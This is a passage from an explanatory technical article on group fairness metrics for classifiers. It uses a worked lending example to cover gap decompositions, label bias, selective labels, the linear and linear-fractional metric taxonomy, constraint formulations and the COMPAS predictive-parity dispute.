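With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, the lender would still have a selection gap of 0.18. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, show that no useful classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity when base rates differ. (Equalized odds also conflicts with predictive parity in that case, unless prediction is perfect.)

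The lender's actual classifier has unequal TPRs as well. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) separates a selection gap into three sources: unequal TPRs, unequal FPRs and unequal base rates. One way to do this starts from the selection rate that group A would have with group B's base rate, which is $b_B\,\mathrm{TPR}_A + (1-b_B)\,\mathrm{FPR}_A$. Group A's real rate is higher by $(b_A-b_B)(\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_A)$. Subtracting group B's rate gives

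$$\text{gap} = b_B(\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{TPR}_B) + (1-b_B)(\mathrm{FPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_B) + (b_A-b_B)(\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_A).$$

For the lender this is

$$0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0 + 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.06 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.24.$$

Equalizing the TPRs at 0.80 removes 0.06 of the gap. The other 0.18 remains even if the lender treats people with the same label equally. If we start from group A's base rate instead, the 0.24 gap splits into 0.12 from the TPRs and 0.12 from the base rates. The claim that three-quarters of the gap comes from base rates therefore depends partly on which baseline is used.

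Equal opportunity alone is compatible with demographic parity, because it does not constrain the FPRs. The lender could accept 24 of the 30 members of group B who would repay and 32 of the 70 who would default. Both groups would then have a TPR of 0.80 and a selection rate of 0.56. But group B's FPR would be 0.46, compared with 0.20 for group A, and the lender would make 18 more bad loans than it does now.

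### Biased labels

All of this assumes that the label is correct. Hardt and colleagues warned that measurements of the target could be unreliable or biased, and they called for scrutiny of those measurements in each application. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) defines label bias as systematic error that differs between groups, as opposed to general noise in the labels.

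Label bias does not always distort the TPR. In the hiring example, 60 of 100 people in each group are qualified, but the recruiters' records mark half of group B's 60 as unqualified. Suppose the mislabeled half is random, and a classifier accepts 48 of the qualified people and 8 of the others in each group, which satisfies equalized odds exactly. The 30 people in group B still recorded as qualified are a random sample of the 60, so the classifier accepts about 24 of them and the measured TPR is still about 0.80. However, the 70 people recorded as unqualified include 30 who are qualified, and the classifier accepts about 24 of those along with 8 of the 40 who are truly unqualified. The measured FPR is therefore about 32/70, or 0.46, far above the true FPR of 0.20.

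These counts match those of the lender that made 18 extra bad loans to reach parity. A classifier that treats both groups identically and one that holds group B to a much lower standard produce the same table, and telling them apart requires knowing how the labels were produced.

The measured TPR matches the real TPR here only because the errors are random within the group. A classifier that has learned the recruiters' prejudices will tend to accept the people the recruiters recorded as qualified. If it reproduces the records exactly, its measured TPR in group B is 1, but its real TPR is 0.50.

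Classifiers easily learn such prejudices when other features reveal the group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, trained ordinary classifiers on the altered data, and measured the TPR gap on test data with the original labels. The last column of the table shows how well the other features predict the group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

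| Data and predicted label | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed | Group predictable from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income), by gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| NIH (disease on chest X-rays), by gender | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Folktables (employment), by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS (no reoffending), by ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

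In the Adult and NIH data, the model could learn to reject women or miss their diseases while treating men much as before. In the other two data sets, the features predict group membership less well, so the false labels lowered the TPR of both groups and the gap changed little. The experiment could detect the damage because it used unaltered test labels. An employer whose test data come from the same recruiters as its training data could not detect the damage this way.

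Collecting more data does not help if the new labels are biased too. With 20% of the labels changed, Ceccon and colleagues found that excluding the disadvantaged group from training gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Labels that the lender never sees

Even accurate repayment records can leave the TPR unknown, because rejected applicants have no chance to repay. Researchers call outcomes recorded only for accepted applicants "selective labels". The lender in the example would know that 48 accepted applicants in group A and 18 in group B repaid, but not that 12 rejected applicants in each group would have repaid too.

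Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that the TPR gap is always zero when measured only on accepted people. Everyone in that pool was accepted, so the TPR is 1 in both groups (48/48 and 18/18). Selection rates do not have this problem because they require no labels.

The credit score study partly avoids the problem of missing outcomes for refused applicants, because it measures default on any account and so includes people whom a new lender would refuse. But about 20% of the Federal Reserve's sample had no score, mainly because they had too few active accounts, and the study can't show how the policies would affect them.

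A lender could instead predict the missing labels, but errors in those predictions distort each group's TPR by a different factor. Valdrighi and colleagues derived the factor as

$$\frac{\text{measured TPR}}{\text{true TPR}} = 1 - \frac{r\,\epsilon}{q},$$

where $r$ is the group's rejection rate, $\epsilon$ is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among the rejected, and $q$ is the share of the group with a positive label once the predictions are filled in. Suppose the lender's model correctly finds 12 good applicants among those rejected in group A but only 6 of the 12 in group B. Then $r\epsilon$ is −0.06 in group B, $q$ is 0.24, and the factor is 1.25. B's measured TPR is 0.75 instead of 0.60, and the disparity shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. A model that underrates the people a lender turns away makes the lender look fairer.

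The direct remedy is to accept some people in order to learn about them. In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019), Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues analyzed a learner that accepts everyone at first, then uses what it has learned to choose classifiers under the constraint that both groups have equal FPRs. The opening phase also satisfies this constraint, since accepting everyone makes both the FPR and the TPR 1 in each group. Analogous results hold when the constraint is on the TPR.

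They proved that such a learner can, with high probability, stay close to the constraint throughout, but it makes more errors as a result. Over $T$ applicants, the extra errors compared with the best fair classifier grow roughly as $T^{2\alpha}$, while the disparity beyond the permitted amount shrinks as $T^{-\alpha}$. The designer chooses $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 1/2, and no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off. With 10,000 applicants, and ignoring constant factors, the learner makes around 100 extra errors if the excess disparity is 0.10, or around 400 if it is 0.05.

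Bechavod and colleagues describe the loss caused by the constraint as mild, and in the long run it is. But a lender would still have to start by lending to everyone, which in the example means 110 bad loans out of 200. The proof also assumes that applicants always come from the same population.

Valdrighi and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed population, since a loan decision can change a person's later finances. Their algorithm estimates the model's errors on rejected people from people the lender accepted at some point, giving more weight to those who most resemble the rejected. It then limits both the measured disparity and the estimated distortion, and it rewards decisions that improve the estimate. In simulations based partly on real data, its fairness and performance came close to those of an agent with access to every label. The algorithm depends on applicants of every type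 having had some chance of acceptance, because a lender that has always used a fixed cut-off has no loans from below it to reweight.

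## The 2019 survey: eleven metrics sorted by their algebra

Selection rates, TPRs and FPRs measure different aspects of fairness, but each is the accepted share of a fixed pool of people. Celis and colleagues used this common form to sort fairness metrics in a paper they presented at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. The paper is mainly about an algorithm for building fair classifiers. To show how widely the algorithm applies, they listed eleven metrics in a table and classified seven as linear and four as linear-fractional.

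### What the table lists

Celis and colleagues write every metric as the probability of one event given another, within a group:

$$q_i(f) = \Pr[\mathcal{E} \mid G_i, \mathcal{E}'].$$

The quantity $q_i(f)$ is the group performance of $G_i$. For the TPR, $\mathcal{E}$ is acceptance ($f=1$) and $\mathcal{E}'$ is a positive true label ($Y=1$). For the selection rate, $\mathcal{E}$ is again acceptance, and the only condition is membership of the group.

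| Metric | Event $\mathcal{E}$ | Condition $\mathcal{E}'$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | $f=1$ | none | linear |
| Conditional selection rate | $f=1$ | $X \in S$ | linear |
| False positive rate (FPR) | $f=1$ | $Y=0$ | linear |
| False negative rate (FNR) | $f=0$ | $Y=1$ | linear |
| True positive rate (TPR) | $f=1$ | $Y=1$ | linear |
| True negative rate (TNR) | $f=0$ | $Y=0$ | linear |
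| Accuracy | $f=Y$ | none | linear |
| False discovery rate | $Y=0$ | $f=1$ | linear-fractional |
| False omission rate | $Y=1$ | $f=0$ | linear-fractional |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | $Y=1$ | $f=1$ | linear-fractional |
| Negative predictive value | $Y=0$ | $f=0$ | linear-fractional |

The table also compares the new algorithm with seven earlier frameworks. A tick means that a framework handles the metric, and a star means that it could if extended. For example, Hardt and colleagues' method for adjusting trained classifiers has ticks for the TPR and FPR and stars for the FNR and TNR. A training method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and co-authors has ticks for the FPR, the FNR and accuracy. None of the seven handles a linear-fractional metric, and Celis and colleagues wrote their paper largely to fill that gap.

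So the table is a comparison chart for one algorithm rather than a systematic review of the literature. It records whether a framework can handle a metric but not how well. In a later paper, Celis and colleagues called it a "comprehensive set of special cases", which overstates its coverage. Equalized odds has no row of its own, although the TPR and FPR rows together cover it. Individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar decisions, is outside the scheme because it does not compare groups. The table also leaves out criteria for probability scores. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) lists several of these, such as the requirement that truly positive people get the same average score in every group.

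### The definition of a linear metric

A metric is linear if every group's performance has the form

$$q_i(f) = \alpha_0^{(i)} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j^{(i)} \Pr[f=1 \mid G_i, \mathcal{A}_j^{(i)}].$$

Each term of the sum is a weight times the acceptance rate in some part of the group, such as its truly positive members. The weights $\alpha_j^{(i)}$ and the constant $\alpha_0^{(i)}$ may depend on the population, for instance through the group's base rate, but not on the classifier. The conditions $\mathcal{A}_j^{(i)}$ may not depend on the classifier either.

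Without that restriction, the definition would exclude almost no metrics. PPV, for example, equals the TPR multiplied by the base rate and divided by the selection rate. For the lender's group A this is (0.60/0.56) × 0.80 = 0.857, a weight times an acceptance rate, but the weight contains the selection rate and so changes whenever the lender accepts another applicant. A condition that depends on $f$ causes the same problem, because the classifier then determines both who is in the pool and who is accepted from it. The TPR avoids this problem because group A's pool of good applicants always has 60 members, so accepting one of them always adds 1/60.

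Mixing two classifiers gives a quick test of linearity, because a linear metric's value for an equal mixture is always the average of its values for the two classifiers. Suppose the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant in group A. On heads it uses its actual classifier, and on tails it uses one that accepts only two people, one who would repay and one who would default. The TPRs of the two classifiers are 0.80 and 0.02, and the mixture's TPR is their average, 0.41. The PPVs are 0.857 and 0.50, which average 0.68, but the mixture accepts 24.5 good applicants and 4.5 bad ones on average, so its PPV is about 0.84.

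In the later paper, Celis and colleagues use a shorter definition, under which a metric is linear if the condition $\mathcal{E}'$ does not depend on $f$. We can check that every such metric has the longer form. An event about one person's decision happens either when the classifier accepts the person and some fact $U$ holds, or when it rejects the person and some fact $V$ holds. For accuracy, $U$ is $Y=1$ and $V$ is $Y=0$. The probability of the event is therefore

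$$\Pr[V \mid G_i, \mathcal{E}'] + \Pr[f=1, U \mid G_i, \mathcal{E}'] - \Pr[f=1, V \mid G_i, \mathcal{E}'].$$

The first term does not involve the classifier. Each of the others is a fixed probability, such as $\Pr[U \mid G_i, \mathcal{E}']$, times an acceptance rate.

The longer formula also fits quantities that are not the probability of any single event. Suppose a bad loan costs five units and the refusal of a good applicant costs one. The average cost per applicant is then

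$$b_i(1-\mathrm{TPR}_i) + 5(1-b_i)\,\mathrm{FPR}_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the base rate. This comes to 0.52 in group A and 0.82 in group B. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *OmniFair*, describe a software system that lets users define fairness metrics of this kind.

Kim and colleagues arrived at the same boundary from the counts of correct and mistaken decisions in each group. They wrote each fairness criterion as an equation and multiplied out the denominators. Equal TPRs become

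$$30 \times \mathrm{TP}_A - 60 \times \mathrm{TP}_B = 0,$$

where TP is the number of accepted applicants who would repay. Every count in this equation has a fixed multiplier. For equal PPVs, the equation contains products of two counts that both depend on the classifier, so Kim and colleagues call that criterion quadratic. Their classification agrees with the 2019 table on every metric that appears in both.

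### The seven linear metrics and their coefficients

The next table gives the formula for each linear metric and its value for the lender's two groups. The conditional selection rate covers applicants above the minimum income in the earlier example.

| Metric | Formula | Coefficients of (TPR, FPR, 1) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | $\Pr[f=1 \mid G_i]$ | $(b_i,\ 1-b_i,\ 0)$ | 0.56 | 0.32 |
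| Conditional selection rate | $\Pr[f=1 \mid G_i, X \in S]$ | none | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR | $\Pr[f=1 \mid G_i, Y=1]$ | $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| FPR | $\Pr[f=1 \mid G_i, Y=0]$ | $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FNR | $1-\mathrm{TPR}_i$ | $(-1,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| TNR | $1-\mathrm{FPR}_i$ | $(0,\ -1,\ 1)$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | $(1-b_i) + b_i\,\mathrm{TPR}_i - (1-b_i)\,\mathrm{FPR}_i$ | $(b_i,\ -(1-b_i),\ 1-b_i)$ | 0.80 | 0.74 |

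The selection rate, the conditional selection rate, the TPR and the FPR are acceptance rates already, so each has a single weight of 1 and no constant. The FNR and TNR are rejection rates. Since the classifier either accepts or rejects each person,

$$\mathrm{FNR}_i = 1 - \mathrm{TPR}_i, \qquad \mathrm{TNR}_i = 1 - \mathrm{FPR}_i.$$

In their appendix, Celis and colleagues apply these identities to the wrong rates. They treat the FNR as linear by definition and use the identities for the FPR and the TNR, but the FPR is the one that needs no identity. Their conclusion that all of these rates are linear is still correct.

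Because of the identities, the FNR gap is the TPR gap with its sign reversed. Any method that limits the difference in TPR also limits the difference in FNR, so the stars that Hardt and colleagues' method received for the FNR and TNR could have been ticks. Limits on ratios do not carry over this way.

Accuracy takes a few more steps. A correct decision is either the acceptance of a truly positive person or the rejection of a truly negative one, so

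$$
\begin{aligned}
\Pr[f=Y \mid G_i] &= \Pr[f=1, Y=1 \mid G_i] + \Pr[f=0, Y=0 \mid G_i] \\
&= b_i\,\mathrm{TPR}_i + (1-b_i)\,\mathrm{TNR}_i \\
&= b_i\,\mathrm{TPR}_i + (1-b_i)(1-\mathrm{FPR}_i) \\
&= (1-b_i) + b_i\,\mathrm{TPR}_i - (1-b_i)\,\mathrm{FPR}_i.
\end{aligned}
$$

For group A this gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.40 + 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.80, and for group B it gives 0.70 + 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.74. Both match the direct counts of 80 and 74 correct decisions out of 100.

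Accuracy is the only one of the seven whose constant differs between groups. A lender that rejected everyone would have a selection rate, TPR and FPR of zero in both groups, but its accuracy would be 0.40 in group A and 0.70 in group B.

The coefficients in the table's third column follow the notation of *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025). The paper describes a classifier's treatment of a group with three numbers: the group's TPR, its FPR and a 1 for the constant term. Each metric is the sum of these numbers multiplied by their coefficients. For the selection rate, this sum is the earlier formula, $b_i\,\mathrm{TPR}_i + (1-b_i)\,\mathrm{FPR}_i$.

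The conditional selection rate has no such coefficients, because the TPR and FPR do not determine it. Suppose the lender rejected ten of the accepted members of group A above the minimum income and instead accepted ten members below it with the same true labels. The TPR and FPR would stay the same, but the acceptance rate above the minimum would fall from 56/70 to 46/70, or from 0.80 to 0.66. Jiang and Dobriban therefore describe their class of metrics as a special case of the one in the 2019 paper.

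The other six metrics depend on only two numbers that the classifier controls, so two of them are often enough to work out the rest. Adding accuracy to the selection rate cancels the FPR and leaves

$$\mathrm{TPR}_i = \frac{\text{accuracy}_i + \text{selection rate}_i - (1-b_i)}{2b_i}.$$

For group B this is (0.74 + 0.32 − 0.70)/0.60 = 0.60. If a lender publishes each group's base rate, selection rate and accuracy, an outsider can calculate the TPR disparity without individual records. The figures need to be precise, though, because a small base rate in the denominator magnifies rounding errors.

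### From rates to individual people

So far each metric is a sum of a few rates. Celis and colleagues also rewrite it as a sum over people, which is the more useful form for deciding whom to accept. They start with a randomized classifier that accepts a person with features $x$ with probability $f(x)$. The acceptance rate in a pool is the average of $f$ over that pool:

$$\Pr[f=1 \mid G_i, \mathcal{A}_j] = \sum_x \Pr[X=x \mid G_i, \mathcal{A}_j]\, f(x).$$

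(With continuous features, the sum becomes an integral.) Bayes' rule converts the distribution of features in the pool into the distribution in the whole population:

$$\Pr[X=x \mid G_i, \mathcal{A}_j] = \frac{\Pr[X=x]\,\Pr[G_i, \mathcal{A}_j \mid X=x]}{\Pr[G_i, \mathcal{A}_j]}.$$

Let $\pi_j^{(i)} = \Pr[G_i, \mathcal{A}_j]$ be the pool's share of the population, and let $\eta_j^{(i)}(x) = \Pr[G_i, \mathcal{A}_j \mid X=x]$ be the probability that a person with features $x$ belongs to the pool. Substituting both into the definition of a linear metric gives

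$$q_i(f) = \alpha_0^{(i)} + \mathbb{E}_X\!\left[f(X) \sum_{j} \eta_j^{(i)}(X)\, \alpha_j^{(i)} / \pi_j^{(i)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_X$ is the average over everyone, whatever their group.

For group B's TPR, the pool is the 30 members of group B who would repay, or 0.15 of the lender's 200 applicants. Each applicant contributes 1/200 of the average, so accepting someone who certainly belongs to the pool adds (1/200)/0.15 = 1/30 to the TPR, which matches direct counting. If an applicant's features indicate only a 50% chance of being in the pool, accepting them adds half as much on average, or 1/60.

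The formula also shows how a classifier can change a disparity without group membership as an input. Such a classifier must give the same $f(x)$ to everyone with features $x$, so each choice affects both groups. Suppose each group has 100 people, and that 30% of the people with certain features are in group A and 70% are in group B. Accepting one of them changes the selection gap by 0.3/100 − 0.7/100 = −0.004 on average. This is why hair length was useful to the classifier in the synthetic hiring data of Lipton and colleagues.

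The error rate is a sum of the same kind. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a person with features $x$ is truly positive, then

$$\Pr[f \neq Y] = \Pr[Y=1] + \mathbb{E}_X\!\left[(1-2\eta(X))\, f(X)\right].$$

If the lender rejected everyone, it would be wrong about the 90 applicants who would repay. Accepting 66 of them removes 66 errors, and accepting 22 applicants who would default adds 22, so the lender makes 90 − 66 + 22 = 46 errors, a rate of 23%. Errors and group rates are both sums over the same decisions, so the lender can compare how much each acceptance changes accuracy with how much it changes a disparity.

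Zhang and colleagues sum over correct predictions instead of acceptances, because training algorithms are already designed to maximize the number of correct predictions. In group A the lender makes 48 correct acceptances and 32 correct rejections. The selection rate is a constant, 0.40, plus 0.01 for each correct acceptance and minus 0.01 for each correct rejection, which is 0.40 + 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.56. Some coefficients in their list belong to the complementary rate. For example, the coefficients labeled FPR are actually for the TNR. This does not affect their method, because they limit only the size of the difference between groups.

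### How much each person adds to a gap

Zeng and colleagues apply the idea to the disparity itself. They call a disparity linear if

$$\mathrm{Dis}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X,A)\, w(X,A)\right]$$

for some weight function $w$ that does not depend on $f$. Here $A$ is the person's group, coded as 1 or 0, and the classifier may use it. The value $w(x,a)$ measures how much it adds to the disparity, or takes from it, to accept a person with features $x$ in group $a$.

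They derive the weights for three gaps, each defined as group 1's rate minus group 0's:

$$
w_{\text{selection}} = \frac{2a-1}{p_a}, \qquad
w_{\text{TPR}} = \frac{(2a-1)\,\eta_a(x)}{p_{a,1}}, \qquad
w_{\text{FPR}} = \frac{(2a-1)\,(1-\eta_a(x))}{p_{a,0}}.
$$

The factor $2a-1$ is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of the population, and $p_{a,y}$ is the share that is in group $a$ and has true label $y$. The function $\eta_a(x)$ is the probability that a person with features $x$ in group $a$ is truly positive.

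To apply these to the lender, let group A be group 1. It makes up half of the 200 applicants, so $w_{\text{selection}}$ is 1/0.5 = 2 for its members, and each acceptance adds 2/200 = 1/100 to the selection gap. Its 60 good applicants are 0.30 of all applicants, so accepting one adds (1/0.30)/200 = 1/60 to the TPR gap. When the true label is known, accepting one person has the following effects.

| Person accepted | Selection gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
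|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | +1/100 | +1/60 | 0 |
| Group A, would default | +1/100 | 0 | +1/40 |
| Group B, would repay | −1/100 | −1/30 | 0 |
| Group B, would default | −1/100 | 0 | −1/70 |

Adding up these effects for everyone the lender accepts reproduces the gaps of 0.24, 0.20 and 0. In the TPR gap, a good applicant in group B counts twice as much as one in group A, because group B has half as many good applicants.

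When deciding, the lender does not know who will repay and must use $\eta_a(x)$ instead. Suppose an applicant in group B has a 70% chance of repaying. On average, accepting them changes the selection gap by −0.01, the TPR gap by −0.7/30 (about −0.023) and the FPR gap by −0.3/70 (about −0.004).

Within each group, all three weights are a fixed number times $\eta_a(x)$ plus another fixed number. Zeng and colleagues call disparities with this property bilinear. Features therefore affect the weights only through the probability of being truly positive. This lets Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the weights for the selection and TPR gaps to estimate the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness from each person's group and that probability, without any features.

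Celis and colleagues classify accuracy as linear, but the accuracy gap does not quite fit the definition of Zeng and colleagues. Under that definition, a classifier that accepts nobody has a disparity of zero, since there is nothing to add up. If the lender accepted nobody, however, its accuracy gap would be 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30. Adding this constant fixes the formula. The lender's acceptances in group A raise the gap by 0.40 and those in group B lower it by 0.04, which gives −0.30 + 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.06, the difference between the groups' accuracies of 0.80 and 0.74.

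### Limits on gaps and ratios

The gaps above are signed, but people often want a number that ignores which group is ahead, and such a number is not linear. Suppose one classifier has a selection gap of +0.24 and another has a gap of −0.24. A lender that tossed a coin for each applicant to decide which classifier to use would have a gap of zero, but the average of the two absolute gaps is 0.24.

Taking a maximum also breaks linearity. Zeng and colleagues measure violations of equalized odds by the larger of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps, and which gap is larger depends on the classifier. With three or more groups, the difference between the highest and lowest group rates is nonlinear for the same reason.

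Ratios fail because the effect of one acceptance depends on the others. One more acceptance in group A lowers the lender's ratio of selection rates from 32/56 to 32/57, a drop of 0.01. If the lender had accepted only 10 people from group A and 8 from group B, the same acceptance would lower the ratio from 0.80 to 0.73.

Fortunately, most methods only need to keep a disparity within a limit, and such a limit can be linear even when the disparity is not. Limiting the absolute gap to $\delta$ is the same as imposing two linear inequalities:

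$$q_A(f) - q_B(f) \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad q_B(f) - q_A(f) \le \delta.$$

With more than two groups, the limit applies to every ordered pair. Equalized odds with two groups requires four inequalities, two for the TPR and two for the FPR.

A required ratio takes one more step. The condition is that the lowest group rate, divided by the highest, is at least $\tau$. This is equivalent to

$$q_i(f) \ge \tau\, q_j(f) \quad \text{for every pair of groups } i \neq j.$$

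If the inequality holds for every pair, it holds for the lowest and highest rates. In the other direction, if the lowest rate is at least $\tau$ times the highest, then every rate is at least $\tau$ times every other. For a linear metric we can write out both sides and collect the terms:

$$\alpha_0^{(i)} - \tau\alpha_0^{(j)} + \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(i)} \Pr[f=1 \mid G_i, \mathcal{A}_l^{(i)}] - \tau \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(j)} \Pr[f=1 \mid G_j, \mathcal{A}_l^{(j)}] \ge 0.$$

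Since the user chooses $\tau$ in advance, every coefficient is fixed and the inequality is linear. Celis and colleagues do this in an appendix, but their printed inequality has group $i$'s coefficients on both sides. The right-hand side should have group $j$'s.

With $\tau = 0.8$, the lender meets the four-fifths rule if group B's selection rate minus 0.8 times group A's is at least zero. The difference is now 0.32 − 0.448 = −0.128. Each extra acceptance in group B adds 0.01 to it, and each extra acceptance in group A subtracts 0.008. Accepting 13 more applicants from group B is therefore just enough to meet the rule, as is accepting 16 fewer from group A.

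The ratio and the inequalities differ in one case, when a classifier accepts nobody. All selection rates are then zero, so their ratio is undefined, but every inequality holds. In an optimization program, these constraints would therefore allow the lender to refuse everyone, and only the accuracy objective discourages it.

For $p$ groups there are $p(p-1)$ inequalities, or 90 for ten groups. When the limit is on a difference, Jiang and Dobriban reduce this to two inequalities per group, or 20 for ten groups. They add one unknown, a central value, and require each group's rate to be within $\delta/2$ of it. The same approach works for ratios if the unknown is an upper bound $u$ and every group's rate must lie between $\tau u$ and $u$.

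OmniFair limits only differences between pairs of groups, not ratios. Ratio constraints on its linear metrics would also be linear, since "B's rate minus 0.8 times A's" is a weighted sum. For a linear-fractional metric, multiplying out the ratio generally leaves products of rates that both depend on the classifier, so the inequality is no longer linear.

All of these constraints are linear in the acceptance probabilities, but not necessarily in a model's parameters. Suppose the lender's classifier accepts every applicant who earns at least a minimum income. Lowering the minimum by a dollar usually changes nothing, but when it reaches the income of another applicant in group B, that group's selection rate jumps by 0.01. Zeng and colleagues note that fairness measures are often neither convex nor differentiable in a model's parameters, which makes it hard to train large models under such constraints.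 A method that chooses the acceptance probabilities directly avoids this difficulty.

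## Predictive parity and the COMPAS dispute

Predictive parity (equal PPVs across groups) was central to a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. PPV is one of the four linear-fractional metrics in the 2019 survey.

### The same counts read two ways

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the tool made very different mistakes with black and white defendants. The reporters had obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who was arrested again within two years.

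ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the counts. It treats any score above 4 as a prediction that the person will reoffend. A positive prediction is bad for the person here, so these defendants are "flagged" rather than accepted.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
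| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The rates follow by division.

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| FPR | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| PPV | 0.63 | 0.59 |

ProPublica emphasized the FPR and the FNR. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low risk.

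Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They argued that the right comparison is PPV, which is similar for the two groups. Of the defendants who were flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated their figures correctly. The 805 black defendants who were flagged but did not reoffend make up 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of black defendants who were flagged. For white defendants, the corresponding shares are 23% and 41%. A judge doesn't know whether a flagged defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know the share of flags that are wrong. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being flagged. In its response to Northpointe, ProPublica said that things look very different to people who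 are wrongly classified.

Raising the cut-off above 4, which some critics called too low, does not remove the disparity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as flags, the FPR was 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found unequal error rates at every cut-off, while PPVs were about equal at cut-offs of 4 and above.

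More seriously, the label records arrests, not crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest a black person than a white person for the same conduct, that difference distorts both sides' figures.

### Why PPV is a quotient

PPV is not linear because its denominator, the number of people accepted, depends on the classifier. In terms of rates,

$$\mathrm{PPV}_i = \frac{b_i\,\mathrm{TPR}_i}{b_i\,\mathrm{TPR}_i + (1-b_i)\,\mathrm{FPR}_i},$$

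where $b_i$ is the group's base rate. The top and the bottom are both linear in the classifier's decisions, but their quotient is not. Celis and colleagues define a linear-fractional metric as any quotient of this kind:

$$q_i(f) = \frac{\alpha_0^{(i)} + \sum_{j} \alpha_j^{(i)} \Pr[f=1 \mid G_i, \mathcal{A}_j^{(i)}]}{\beta_0^{(i)} + \sum_{j} \beta_j^{(i)} \Pr[f=1 \mid G_i, \mathcal{B}_j^{(i)}]}.$$

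As before, the weights and conditions must not depend on the classifier. A linear metric is the special case where the denominator is 1.

The lender's group B, with 30 applicants who would repay and 70 who would default, illustrates the effect of the denominator in PPV. Suppose one rule has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. It accepts 24 good applicants and 14 bad ones, so its PPV is 24/38, or 0.632. A second rule accepts everyone, so its PPV is the base rate, 0.30. Suppose the lender then tosses a fair coin for each applicant to decide which rule to use.

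| | Good accepted | Bad accepted | TPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 24 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.632 |
| Accept everyone | 30 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| Coin toss | 27 | 42 | 0.90 | 0.391 |
| Average of the two rules | | | 0.90 | 0.466 |

As in the earlier coin-toss test, the mixture's TPR is the average of the two rules' TPRs, but its PPV is not the average of their PPVs. The second rule accepts 100 people and the first only 38, so most of the people the mixture accepts come from the second rule. Weighting the two PPVs by 38 and 100 gives the correct PPV of 0.391.

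This complicates optimization. If two classifiers each have equal TPRs across groups, so does any mixture of them, but a mixture of two classifiers that satisfy predictive parity may not satisfy it. Suppose one classifier accepts 10 people in group A, 9 of them good, and 20 in group B, 18 of them good, so both PPVs are 0.90. Another accepts 100 people in group A, 60 of them good, and 20 in group B, 12 of them good, so both PPVs are 0.60. Choosing between the two by coin toss gives a PPV of 69/110, or 0.63, in group A and 30/40, or 0.75, in group B. The set of classifiers that satisfy predictive parity is therefore not convex, and standard methods for finding the best classifier in a set rely on convexity.

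### What unequal base rates rule out

Dividing the number of good applicants accepted by the number of bad ones accepted turns the formula for PPV into a product:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPV}_i}{1-\mathrm{PPV}_i} = \frac{b_i}{1-b_i} \times \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_i}{\mathrm{FPR}_i}.$$

The left side is the odds that a positive prediction is correct. On the right are the odds that a random member of the group is positive, multiplied by a ratio that measures how well the classifier separates the two classes. Chouldechova writes the same identity with the FPR on its own:

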